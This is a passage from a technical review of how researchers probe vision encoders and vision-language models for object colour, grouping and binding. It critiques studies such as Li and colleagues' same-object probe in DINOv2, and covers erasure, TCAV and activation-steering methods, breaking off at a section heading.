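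The effect is small, but the design rules out a confound that the encoder experiments do not. All the rings had the same shape, so the classifier could not have learned that fruit is red or that long things are yellow. It could succeed only if a grey strawberry produced activity resembling the response to actual red. Chen and colleagues trained and tested their canonical-colour probes on greyscale photographs of objects, so the probes could have used any group or shape that goes with a colour.

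A further experiment by Bannert and Bartels was closer to theirs and had the same difficulty. They trained classifiers on grey images of four of the objects and tested them on the other four. Accuracy was 37 per cent in a colour-sensitive region and 30 per cent in one that responds to object shape. To check whether objects of the same colour looked alike, they ran the analysis on a computer model of shape recognition, which reached 28 per cent, not significantly above chance. Accuracy in the colour-sensitive region was clearly higher than in this control, but accuracy in the shape region was only slightly higher. Bannert and Bartels acknowledge that the control can't completely rule out the possibility that objects of the same colour looked alike.

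They interpret the result in V1 as feedback from later visual areas that have identified the object. The encoders discussed here have no feedback between layers, so if a probe can decode canonical colour at an early layer, before the object's identity is decodable, it is more likely to be using texture, brightness or the object's broad category than knowledge of the specific object.

Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, repeated the approach with three monkeys and the fruit and vegetables in their diet. Classifiers trained on coloured stripes identified the canonical colours of grey images above chance in six of seven colour-sensitive areas. Monkeys have essentially no language, so the association can evidently arise from seeing alone. When the researchers trained classifiers on objects instead of stripes, shape was a possible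 confound because both yellow items, banana and corn, were elongated. They removed these items and repeated the analysis with red and green items of similar shape, and the classifiers still worked in three areas.

They also swapped the colours to make green strawberries and red cabbages, then trained classifiers to separate correctly coloured objects from wrongly coloured ones. Neither colour nor object alone gives the answer here, because every object appears in both colours. Adding the two together doesn't help a linear classifier either. Suppose its score is $u(\text{colour}) + v(\text{object})$. Then

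$$s(\text{red strawberry}) + s(\text{green cabbage}) = s(\text{green strawberry}) + s(\text{red cabbage}),$$

since both sides contain the same four terms. The left side should be positive and the right side negative, which is impossible. To succeed, the classifier needs activity that depends on the *combination* of colour and object. Two areas provided it. The same objects occurred in training and test, however, so the classifier could have learned the combinations one by one. A version for encoders should hold out objects, so that a probe trained on strawberries and cabbages has to judge whether a banana has its usual colour.

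### Building test images that separate colour from object

The first step is to choose the objects, because a canonical colour is a useful label only if people agree on it. *Transferring Knowledge from Vision to Language* (2021) describes a set of 109 items, each included only if at least 8 of 11 annotators named the same colour. This is stricter than accepting any Wikidata entry with a single colour. Every group should contain several canonical colours, preferably on similar shapes. Lemons and limes are a good pair, as are tennis balls and cricket balls. If the available objects don't allow this, the researcher should hold out whole groups and report the accuracy of guessing the colour from the group.

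For surface colour, each object should appear in every colour equally often, so that the object gives no information about its colour. One new colour per object isn't enough. Visual CounterFact picks the new colour from the five least likely ones, so somebody who knew only the object and those five colours could guess correctly 20 per cent of the time. If all ten colours were equally common, that would fall to 10 per cent.

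Changing an image's hue in HSV also changes its brightness in greyscale. Pure yellow and pure blue have the same "value" in HSV, but by the formula given earlier their greyscale brightness is 0.89 and 0.11 respectively. Changing the hue in a colour space with a separate lightness scale, such as CIELAB, avoids this, but the colours are less vivid because no saturated blue is as light as a saturated yellow. Researchers should also edit the pictures that keep their normal colour, for example by repainting a red strawberry in a slightly different red. Otherwise a probe can use traces of editing to predict that the colour is unusual.

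The training images for a surface-colour probe can show objects with no typical colour, as Bannert and Bartels did with rings. Mugs, cars and T-shirts come in many colours, so a probe trained on them has little chance to learn which colour belongs to which object. If the probe has learned to detect surface colour, it should output "blue" for a blue banana and "grey" for a grey one. If it outputs "yellow" for the grey banana more often than for other grey objects of the same shape and brightness, the encoder's response to the grey banana must have something in common with its response to yellow surfaces.

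## Evidence for whole objects: category, instance and grouping

A colour probe may rely on the object's identity, and a category probe may rely on the object's surroundings, such as the plate beside a fork. These cues can make a probe accurate even if the activations don't separate objects from their backgrounds or from each other.

### How much the background gives away

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut the objects out of ImageNet photographs and filled the holes with an inpainting model. When image models were given only the objects, on black, white or noise, their accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 points. When given only the backgrounds, six representative models still classified the missing object correctly 13.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes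 most similar to the right one.

They also pasted objects onto the backgrounds of other classes. Across 35 models, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower when the background came from the least similar classes than when it came from the most similar ones. This is better evidence than the drop on plain backgrounds, because cut-outs on black lack context and also look unfamiliar, whereas every picture compared here is a composite. Most of these models were complete classifiers, but a classifier's last layer is usually a linear function of the network's features, so a linear probe on the same features can use the same cues.

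Background swaps also need a control, because any new background may change the activations. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) compares swaps to a different type of background with swaps to another background of the same type, using 23,176 composites of birds and keeping each bird's position and size fixed. In one test setting, different-type swaps moved the score of the originally predicted class 1.67 and 1.56 times as far as same-type swaps in two CLIP models, and 1.39 times as far in SigLIP. A researcher who made only different-type swaps would have attributed too much of the change to the type of background.

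*Response Wide Shut?* reports that removing the background helped vision-language models when the object was clearly visible, probably because it removed distracting objects. When the object was masked, the models could still find hints in the background. A category probe should therefore be scored on images that show only the background, as well as on images with swapped backgrounds.

### Two objects of the same category

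Even a probe that ignores the background may not distinguish two animals in one photograph. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) tested this with pairs of questions, such as "What color is the above animal?" and the same question about the animal below. The two animals had different colours, and a pair counted as correct only if both answers were right. The probes received the question and activations from a frozen SigLIP encoder.

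Probes that used one vector for the whole image got about 4 per cent of pairs right, compared with 2.3 per cent for a probe given only the question. When the question could influence which patches were averaged, the score rose to 17 per cent. When the researchers marked the correct region, it reached 33 per cent.

The encoder's patch vectors therefore contained information that was hard to extract from the whole-image vector. If the upper animal covers 4 of 196 patches, a change in its colour moves the average patch vector by only about 2 per cent of the change in those patches. A probe could compensate with large weights if the rest of the picture stayed the same, but it varies too. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference for combinations of features such as colour and shape. The class token held less than half of the information about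 these combinations, while the patch vectors held nearly all of it.

### The same-object probe

To test grouping, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, defined a property, IsSameObject, that is true if two patches of an image belong to the same object. They trained several probes to predict it from the patches' activation vectors, $x$ and $y$, at one layer. In the formulas below, $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability and $b$ stands for trained constants.

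| Probe | Formula | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $\sigma(Wx + Wy + b)$ | A weighted sum of the two vectors |
| Diagonal quadratic | $\sigma(x^\top D y + b)$, with $D$ diagonal | Products of matching dimensions |
| Full quadratic | $\sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b)$ | Products of any two dimensions |
| Class | $p^\top q$, with $p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_c x + b)$ and $q = \mathrm{softmax}(W_c y + b)$ | The predicted category of each patch |

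In the full quadratic probe, $W_2$ is $W_1$ with the signs of some rows reversed, so swapping $x$ and $y$ does not change the score. Another probe used the class formula with labels for individual objects instead of categories.

The photographs came from ADE20K, where people have outlined and labelled the objects. Li and colleagues divided each photograph into 1,369 patches. In every round of training, they drew 64 of these at random and compared all pairs. Most pairs come from different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6 per cent of the time. The table shows results for the full quadratic probe at each model's best layer. Depth runs from 0 at the start of the model to 1 at the end.

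| Model | Depth of best layer | Points above baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 0.78 | 17.6 | 90.2% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 0.77 | 16.2 | 88.8% |
| DINOv2-Base | 0.82 | 14.9 | 87.5% |
| DINOv2-Small | 1.00 | 14.1 | 86.7% |
| Supervised ViT-L | 0.39 | 11.6 | 84.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L | 0.65 | 10.3 | 82.9% |
| MAE ViT-L | 0.13 | 3.7 | 76.3% |

MAE learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images. Its architecture is much the same as that of the other models, so Li and colleagues conclude that grouping comes from particular kinds of training rather than from the architecture.

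The comparison with DINOv2 isn't quite even. To give every model the same patches, the researchers resized the photographs for the other models and, for CLIP, cut them into separate crops of 224 by 224 pixels. If the two ends of a sofa fell into different crops, the vector for one end could not reflect the other. DINOv2 processed the whole photograph at once, which may account for part of its lead over CLIP.

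### What the comparisons between probes rule out

The linear probe did much worse than the quadratic ones. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents grouping in quadratic form, but a linear probe can't solve this task however the model represents it. It adds up one score per patch, so it fails for the same reason as the additive score for strawberries and cabbages. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be patches of one object, $b_1$ and $b_2$ patches of another, and $s$ the linear score before $\sigma$. Then

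$$s(a_1,a_2) + s(b_1,b_2) = s(a_1,b_1) + s(a_2,b_2),$$

although the left side should be positive and the right side negative. The linear probe's failure therefore says nothing about the model.

The full quadratic probe's lead over the diagonal one is more informative, because it suggests that the useful information lies in combinations of dimensions rather than in a few separate ones. But the full probe also has far more weights to adjust. For DINOv2-Large, whose vectors have 1,024 numbers, it has 524,800 weights and the diagonal probe has 1,024. Some of its lead may therefore come from its greater capacity to learn the task from the labels.

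The most important comparison is with the class probe. Even an ideal class probe would wrongly group the patches of two identical red mugs, so a pairwise probe that separates them must use something other than category. Since the quadratic probe outperformed the class probe from the middle layers onward, Li and colleagues conclude that the model encodes finer cues to identity than category.

Their average score can't support this conclusion, because pairs from two objects of the same category are too rare. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) reconstructs their procedure and finds that only 1.0 per cent of pairs are of this kind. A probe that identified category perfectly, and used nothing else, would therefore be about 99 per cent accurate, well above the quadratic probe's 90.2. These pairs can explain at most about one point of the quadratic probe's lead. Any remaining lead must come from pairs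 that a better class probe would also have got right.

The class probe is also at a disadvantage because it is trained to name categories, not to compare patches. Suppose it gives two patches of a sofa the same probabilities, one-third each for "sofa", "armchair" and "bed". Their score is $3 \times (1/3)^2 = 0.33$, so the probe labels them "different" even though its two predictions are identical. The probe for individual objects has a different disadvantage because it must assign each patch to one of at most ten numbered objects without seeing the other patch.

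### Separating grouping from other features

Li and colleagues assume that a patch's activation vector is the sum of a feature part and a grouping part, $h = f + g$. The feature part describes properties such as texture and shape, and the grouping part indicates which other patches belong to the same object. If $A$ and $B$ are identical objects in one image, their matching patches $A_i$ and $B_i$ should have nearly the same features, so that

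$$h(B_i) - h(A_i) \approx g(B_i) - g(A_i).$$

Li and colleagues placed four copies of a red car in an image, each aligned the same way to the patch grid, and subtracted the vectors of the first car from those of the other three. Plotted along their three main directions of variation, the differences formed three distinct clusters, one for each of those three cars. Li and colleagues take this to show that the model marks objects in a small number of dimensions.

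Position alone could produce the same clusters. Suppose the activations encode a patch's row and column, $r$, as a linear term $Pr$, and contain no grouping information at all. The second car is the first one shifted by some amount $t$, so

$$h(B_i) - h(A_i) = P(r_{B_i} - r_{A_i}) = Pt$$

for every patch $i$. Each car has its own shift and would form its own tight cluster. Li and colleagues themselves prove that identical patches can be told apart only by their position embeddings.

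Ordinary photographs rarely contain identical patches, so for these Li and colleagues used the trained quadratic probe to extract the grouping part, $g(x) = h(x)^\top W$ with $W = W_1^\top W_2$. They also applied the probe to a test picture with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. The probe mostly grouped similar surfaces in early layers, separated the objects in middle layers, and increasingly treated all the cars as one object in late layers. Linear probes for a patch's coordinates became clearly less accurate at layer 21 of 24. Li and colleagues suggest that the model uses position to separate objects and later discards it.

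### The ablation

Li and colleagues tested whether the grouping part matters by altering it at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. In one experiment, they shuffled it among the patches of an image. In the other, they partly or completely replaced each patch's grouping part with the average for its object, using the true object outlines.

They then retrained linear readouts for two tasks. Semantic segmentation labels each region by category, while instance segmentation also separates objects of the same category. Both scores measure overlap with the true regions, in per cent. The last column gives DINOv2's training loss without two of its usual terms; lower is better.

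| Change to the grouping part | Semantic | Instance | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Half shuffled | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| All shuffled | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |
| Half replaced by object average | 44.91 | 36.37 | not measured |
| Fully replaced by object average | 43.59 | 37.02 | not measured |

Full shuffling reduced the instance score by 20 per cent and the semantic score by 11 per cent, and raised the loss by 9 per cent. A larger effect on instances would be expected if the shuffled part helps to separate objects. But that part may also contain position, colour or category, because any information that predicts grouping would have helped the probe. Shuffling an equally large part of the activations that the probe doesn't use would have shown how much of the damage any shuffle of that size causes.

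The gains from averaging are weaker evidence because the averages are taken over the true outlines, so the readout already has part of the answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a clean split between features and grouping, and that they haven't established a causal link between grouping and performance on other tasks.

### Could similarity or position explain the result?

Patches that look alike often belong to the same object, so raw similarity is an obvious alternative explanation. Li and colleagues tested this with a cosine-similarity probe, but the probe's only trained parameter is the constant $b$. The printed formula also subtracts the similarity, which would make similar patches less likely to count as one object. This may be a misprint, but the baseline is too weak even with the sign corrected.

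Training with cross-entropy sets $b$ so that the average predicted probability matches the true share of same-object pairs, 27.4 per cent. This requires an average score of about −0.97. If the average similarity is $\bar c$, then $b \approx -0.97 - \bar c$. Similarity can't exceed 1, so the highest possible score is

$$1 + b \approx 0.03 - \bar c.$$

Whenever the average similarity is above 0.03, every score is negative and the probe always outputs "different". It then scores exactly 72.6 per cent, no matter how useful similarity might be. A trainable multiplier on the similarity would avoid this problem.

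Another of their baselines, a learned threshold on the distance between the two patches' embeddings, reached 77.16 per cent. That is well short of 90.2 per cent, so a simple measure of similarity doesn't explain most of the result. Li and colleagues report no probe on raw pixels, on an untrained network or on the patches' coordinates alone.

The missing position baseline is the most serious gap, because neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object. *Objects as Addresses* measures how well nearness predicts a shared object, using AUC, the probability that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair. For patch pairs from objects of the same category in COCO, another photo collection, nearness alone gave an AUC of 0.79, where chance is 0.5.

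### Does the probe find grouping or compute it?

A quadratic probe can calculate the distance between two patches even if the model never does. Suppose each activation vector linearly encodes the patch's coordinates $r$, their squared length $\lVert r\rVert^2$ and a constant. The probe can multiply these terms to obtain

$$2\,r_x^\top r_y - \lVert r_x\rVert^2 - \lVert r_y\rVert^2 = -\lVert r_x - r_y\rVert^2,$$

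which is highest for the closest patches. It could score well above the baseline in this way, although the model had stored only where each patch is.

Li and colleagues point out that self-attention is itself quadratic. An attention head scores patches $i$ and $j$ by multiplying a query vector $W_Q h_i$ by a key vector $W_K h_j$, which gives

$$h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j.$$

Attention scores have the same form as the probe, so the next layer could make a similar comparison in a single step. That is a good reason to prefer a quadratic probe to a larger neural network. But the next layer may not make that comparison, since its query and key matrices may be quite different from the probe's. On a test picture, attention in the middle layers correlated with the probe's scores at only 0.16 and 0.20. Li and colleagues consider a modest correlation unsurprising because attention has many other functions.

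*Objects as Addresses* provides stronger evidence by examining the heads directly. It compares only patches from objects of the same category and balances same-object and different-object pairs by direction and distance, so neither category nor relative position can indicate whether two patches belong to the same object. For example, if some same-object pairs lie three columns and one row apart, the test includes equally many different-object pairs with that offset.

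On held-out photographs, attention in one head of DINOv2 reached an AUC of 0.795 in this test, while cosine similarity between patch vectors reached only 0.563. At least one head therefore compares patches in a way that separates objects of the same category. The study trained no probe, so the low score for cosine similarity doesn't show that Li and colleagues' quadratic probe would fail the same test.

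The researchers also calculated the average location that each patch attends to in this attention head, which they call the patch's attention address. Different parts of one person, such as the head and torso, tended to have similar addresses. Distance between addresses separated people with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for similarity between patch vectors. This result is hard to explain by appearance, because one person's head looks more like another person's head than like a torso.

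### Replications and conflicting results

In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) repeated the probing with DINOv2 and DINOv3 and looked at where the probe failed. For pairs of patches within one object, accuracy fell from 97.5 per cent on objects of two to four patches to 61.6 per cent on those of 64 or more. The main cause was the distance between patches. In COCO photographs, the probe's average probability for same-object pairs fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than fifteen patches apart.

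Singal argues that grouping persists at long range, since the probability for same-object pairs levels off at 0.44 instead of falling to zero. Judging this claim requires the probability for different-object pairs at the same distance. If that were also 0.44, the probe could not group distant patches.

Category also influenced the probe. The probe was 12 to 13 points less accurate at rejecting pairs from different objects when both objects had the same category, and the gap was still 12.6 points after matching the pairs for distance. The gap was only 5 to 6 points for a threshold on cosine similarity, so the trained probe relied on category more than raw similarity did. This may be because category is a useful cue in the training pairs.

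In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) removed category and colour as cues by drawing two identical blobs close together. They trained quadratic probes on these pictures and tested them on new ones, some with the blobs' patches rotated or shuffled to break up the outline. Across seven models, the probes were 90 to 99 per cent accurate on intact blobs and 81 to 87 per cent accurate on scrambled ones, against a baseline of 50.1 per cent. An unbroken outline therefore accounts for at most 6 to 12 points of accuracy, and position is the most obvious explanation for much of the rest.

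Their result for MAE conflicts with the claim that it hardly groups patches at all:

| Study | Test | MAE | Comparison model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Quadratic probe, photographs | 76.3% | DINOv2-Large, 90.2% | 72.6% |
| Singal | Bilinear probe, photographs (AUC) | 0.54 | CLIP, 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Tartaglini and Lepori | Quadratic probe, identical blobs | 99.0% | DINOv2-Base, 98.7% | 50.1% |
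| *Objects as Addresses* | Attention in a selected head, photographs (AUC) | 0.812 | DINOv2-Base, 0.795 | 0.50 |

The blobs are much simpler than photographs, and MAE's success with them may show only that it encodes position. That explanation doesn't work for the attention result, which controls for relative position. MAE seems to hold usable grouping information in some attention heads, although probes on its patch vectors find little of it in photographs. So the low probe scores are weak evidence that MAE has not learned to group.

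Better evidence that training matters comes from *Objects as Addresses*, which isolates the part of a DINOv2 query that selects a region of the image to attend to. In the matched test, this part had an AUC of 0.872 on one set of photographs and 0.823 on another. An untrained network scored 0.517 and 0.537 on the same measurement, so the architecture alone can't explain the result. Once the pairs are properly matched, the untrained baseline for grouping is close to chance, unlike the baseline for mean colour.

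The same test could be run on a trained quadratic probe, with same-category pairs matched for offset in both training and test data. If the probe scored well above both a probe on an untrained network and a probe on coordinates, that would be good evidence that the patch vectors themselves encode grouping.

Distinguishing two identical objects in one picture doesn't show that a model recognises an individual object from one photograph to the next. When the researchers moved one of two identical zebras within a picture, that zebra's attention address in DINOv2 moved by an average of 4.68 patches, while the other zebra's moved by 0.98. An address that depends on location can distinguish two zebras in one picture, but it can't identify the same zebra standing somewhere else in another. Testing for this kind of recognition requires several photographs of each individual, taken in different places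 and from different angles, along with photographs of other individuals that look much the same.

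## Interventions that test whether the model uses the feature

Of the tests so far, only Li and colleagues' shuffling of DINOv2's activations checks whether later layers use what a probe finds. Interventions check this by changing the activations partway through the model, running the remaining layers, and comparing the outputs.

The three main designs are erasure, swapping and steering. Erasure removes a feature to measure what the model can no longer do. Swapping replaces the feature's value in one image with its value in another, so that a red mug's activations carry the blue of a different mug. Steering moves the activations along a concept vector, for example from red towards blue, to see whether the model then reports a blue mug. Each design needs one or more directions that represent the feature. A probe's weights are often a poor choice for these directions, even though they are the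 obvious one.

### Detecting a feature and carrying it

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained the problem for brain recordings. It also applies to a layer of a network. Suppose the layer has only two numbers,

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d,$$

where $s$ is the redness of the object and $d$ is noise, such as the lighting. Since $x_1 - x_2 = s$, a linear probe with weights $w = (1, -1)$ recovers redness perfectly. But if the object becomes redder and the lighting stays the same, only $x_1$ changes, so the signal lies along $a = (1, 0)$. The second number contains no information about redness, and the probe gives it a large weight only to cancel the noise.

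The two directions are 45 degrees apart in this example, but the angle can be much larger. If $x_2$ contained the noise at a tenth of its strength, the perfect probe would be $(1, -10)$, which is 84 degrees away from the signal direction.

Haufe and colleagues give a formula for converting one direction into the other. Multiply the probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations, $\Sigma_x$, and divide by the variance of the probe's output. If $s$ and $d$ are independent, with variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$, then

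$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2+\sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \\ \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The probe's output is $s$, so dividing by $\sigma_s^2$ gives $(1, 0)$.

For a yes-or-no label, an easier way to get the feature's direction is to subtract the average activation of images without the feature from the average of those with it. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared these mean differences with classifier weights in image networks in *Navigating Neural Space*. They made pairs of images with and without a feature, such as extra brightness or a printed timestamp, so they knew how the feature changed the activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and on three sets of images, the mean differences were closer to the actual change than the classifier weights were. The classifier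 weights were better at separating images with the feature from those without it. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a probe becomes more accurate as it turns away from the signal direction to avoid correlated noise, while the mean difference does not shift.

A mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the two groups, so if the red photographs contain more fruit, the "red" vector also points partly towards fruit.

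### Erasing a feature

The simplest way to erase a feature is to remove the activations' component along the probe's weights:

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

In the two-number example, this turns $(s+d,\; d)$ into $(s/2+d,\; s/2+d)$. Half of the redness remains, and a new probe could detect it, though less accurately because it can no longer cancel the noise. Researchers therefore fit another probe, remove its direction too, and repeat until linear probes do no better than the baseline.

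Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used this procedure in *Amnesic Probing* (2021), erasing grammatical properties from a language model's activations and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting words. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions, because removing any part of the activations may worsen predictions. How well a probe could decode a property was a poor guide to how much erasing it worsened the model's predictions.

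LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, needs only one step and changes the activations as little as possible. It relies on the fact that a linear probe can't beat a constant guess if every class has the same average activation. For a single yes-or-no feature, the edit amounts to

$$h' = h - \big(w^\top (h-\mu)\big)\,a,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation, $w$ is the least-squares probe and $a$ is the signal direction, scaled so that $w^\top a = 1$. The probe measures how much redness there is, and the edit subtracts that amount along the signal direction. If redness averages zero, the example becomes $(d, d)$, with no redness left and the noise intact.

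Erasing a feature can lower a model's accuracy even if the model doesn't use that feature, because the erased directions may carry other information. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that erasing a concept from a medical language model lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, but estimates that 88 per cent of the signal used to find the concept was shared with other computation that the task needed. Erasing a "red" direction that points partly towards fruit might likewise harm fruit recognition in a model that never uses colour to recognise fruit. Checking several tasks helps, because an edit that removes only colour should make the model worse at naming colours but leave it about as good at counting objects.

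The model may use a feature even if erasing it does not harm performance. Both methods erase only what a linear probe can read, and the later layers are nonlinear, so they may be able to use what remains. Other patches may also hold copies of the information, since a background patch can pick up the mug's colour through self-attention before the layer where the researcher erases it.

### TCAV: sensitivity to a concept

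Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) in 2018. It uses the model's gradients to predict what a very small steering step would do, without editing the activations. For example, a researcher could use TCAV to test whether an image classifier uses red to recognise fire engines.

1. Train a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations for red pictures from those for random pictures. Its weights are the concept vector $v$.
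2. For each picture $x$ of a fire engine, calculate the gradient of the "fire engine" score $f$ with respect to the activations and multiply it by the concept vector: $S(x) = \nabla f(h(x))^\top v$. If the result is positive, a small step towards red would raise the score.
3. Record the share of fire-engine pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive. This is the TCAV score.
4. Repeat the procedure many times with new random pictures, and also with random pictures in place of the red ones. The result counts only if the scores for red differ significantly from those for these "random concepts".

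The last step is essential. If the rest of the network is linear, as it is just before the output of many classifiers, the gradient is the same for every picture. For a given vector, $S(x)$ then has the same sign for every picture, so even a meaningless vector scores exactly 0 or 1. Only repeating the test shows that random vectors get one score or the other by chance.

Because the score counts signs, it also doesn't measure the size of the effect. A concept that raises the "fire engine" score by a negligible amount in every picture gets the maximum score of 1.

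Comparisons with random concepts can't reveal a vector that consistently points in the wrong direction. In the two-number example, the classifier finds $(1, -1)$ every time. If the network's score depends only on $x_2$, its gradient is $(0, 1)$ and the sensitivity is $-1$, even though redness doesn't affect the score. The sensitivity can also be 0 when redness does raise the score, as happens when the score is $x_1 + x_2$. Pahde and colleagues found the same kind of error in a simulation, where the measured sensitivity of a model that didn't use the concept depended on the direction of the noise.

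Another test applied TCAV to drawings of birds in ten classes. Each class had one defining part, such as the beak or wings, and all the other parts were random, so the networks had to use the defining part to classify the birds. TCAV detected this dependence as strongly as its score allows in all three networks when the concept direction was the difference between mean activations, but in only one when the direction came from a linear classifier's weights.

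Nicolson and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, describe another problem called entanglement, in which a vector for one concept may also respond to a different concept. A "red" vector that points partly towards fruit would pass the test against random concepts, because random pictures don't contain an excess of either red or fruit. To detect the overlap, the researcher needs a specific comparison, such as the same test with green fruit and red cars. Nicolson and colleagues also found that concept vectors can be inconsistent between layers and can depend on where in the image the concept appears.

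### Steering the reported colour

In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) steered the colours reported by Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They edited the 256 image vectors as these passed from the projector to the language decoder.

They made concept vectors for red, green, blue, yellow, orange and purple in three ways:

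- **Probe.** They trained one probe per colour on synthetic scenes containing several coloured shapes. Each probe learns a single vector $u$ and uses it twice, to decide how much weight each patch gets and to score the weighted average of the patches.
- **PCA probe.** They took the vectors from the probes and kept only the main directions in which these vectors differ from each other.
- **Average.** They averaged activations from images of a single coloured shape in varying positions, then subtracted the overall average across concepts.

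To steer from colour $A$ to colour $B$, they scaled the concept vectors to length 1 and changed every image vector $h$ to

$$h' = h - (h^\top v_A)\,v_A + (h^\top v_A)\,v_B.$$

This intervention removes the component along $A$ and adds an equally large one along $B$. The test used 60 photographs, ten for each colour, and the model had to name the object's colour in one word. The test included only photographs for which the model had answered correctly without steering, and a trial counted as successful if the model named the new colour.

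| Measurement | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy on new synthetic scenes | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Steering success, probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Steering success, PCA probe | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Steering success, average | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

So in two of the models, steering vectors taken from almost perfect probes hardly worked. The success of the averages is good evidence that the language decoder uses these directions to name colours. An edit that merely confused the model could not explain that success, because each photograph had five possible target colours, and an answer that didn't depend on the target would match it at most 20 per cent of the time on average.

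The experiment provides less evidence about how the model ties a colour to an object. The edit affects every patch, and each photograph shows one main object, so turning the whole picture blue would be enough to produce the same result.

In a harder test, Savietto and colleagues used synthetic images with many shapes. They made vectors for 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes, such as "red square", then tried to turn one object into another. After the edit, the model had to report the new object, stop reporting the old one, and still report a third object that was in the picture throughout. They also tried a simpler probe that gives every patch the same weight.

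| Source of the vector | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| PCA probe | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Equal-weight probe | 53.5% | 2.9% | 10.4% |
| Equal-weight PCA probe | 37.8% | 3.0% | 20.8% |
| Average | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

The original probes were 98.0 to 99.9 per cent accurate on new images, yet edits using their vectors almost never succeeded. Random yes-or-no answers to the three questions would have succeeded 12.5 per cent of the time, so a score near zero suggests that the edits mostly left the model's answers unchanged. Averages worked best in two models but not in InternVL2.5.

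Shape was much harder to steer than colour. On photographs with questions such as "What shape is the sign?", steering with averages succeeded 19.7 per cent of the time in Qwen2.5-VL, 1.1 per cent in InternVL2.5 and 25.8 per cent in Gemma 3. PCA probes did best in InternVL2.5, at 22 per cent. Savietto and colleagues suggest that the colour of a synthetic shape is much like the colour of a real object, but a perfectly drawn square has little in common with square things in photographs.

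The mix of shapes also lowered these figures. Squares made up 126 of the 297 photographs, and steering away from "square" worked at most 2 per cent of the time. In Qwen2.5-VL, by contrast, steering away from "star" worked 86 per cent of the time. If each starting shape had equal weight, the averages' success rate in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 would rise to about 32 per cent, still far below the results for colour.

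Low-level features aren't always easier to steer, however. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested CLIP on pictures of colour words in coloured ink, such as "RED" in blue. Steering the written word worked for every pair of words, but steering the ink colour was less effective. The ink-colour vectors were less than half as long as the word vectors and pointed in similar directions to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.79. Subtracting one ink-colour vector and adding another therefore changed the activations little.

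Steering can also target a property that only a whole object has. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied whether a model treats an object as one the question refers to. The researchers took an object's vectors when the question referred to it, subtracted its vectors when the question didn't, and averaged the differences over many examples. In one demonstration, they asked how many green shapes a picture contained and added the averaged vector to the patches of a blue cross. The model answered "2", apparently counting the cross as well. Because the edit changed only one object's patches, it tests an object-level feature more directly than an edit to the whole image would.

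### Evidence from the models' errors

Savietto and colleagues also compared their vectors with the mistakes the models make without any steering. They asked the models whether a picture of 2 to 40 coloured shapes contained a certain object, such as a purple heart. Accuracy fell as the vector for the most similar other shape got closer to the target's. When the target was present, the correlation between accuracy and this similarity was between −0.90 and −0.97.

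The researchers averaged trials with similar distances before computing these correlations, which hides the variation between individual trials and makes the correlations look stronger than they are. Shapes that share a colour or outline with the target also have vectors similar to the target's, so counting shared features might predict the errors just as well.

A second task avoids this problem by using only colour. The models saw a set of coloured squares and had to choose the one most similar to a target colour. Savietto and colleagues had made vectors for 100 hues, which formed a closed loop with the greens bunched together. Similarity between these vectors correlated with the models' confidence at 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance around the colour wheel. Vector similarity was hardly any better than colour-wheel distance at predicting which square a model would choose.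 The vectors therefore seem to capture something about how the models compare colours, but only an edit can show that the models rely on them.

### Why accurate probes steered so badly

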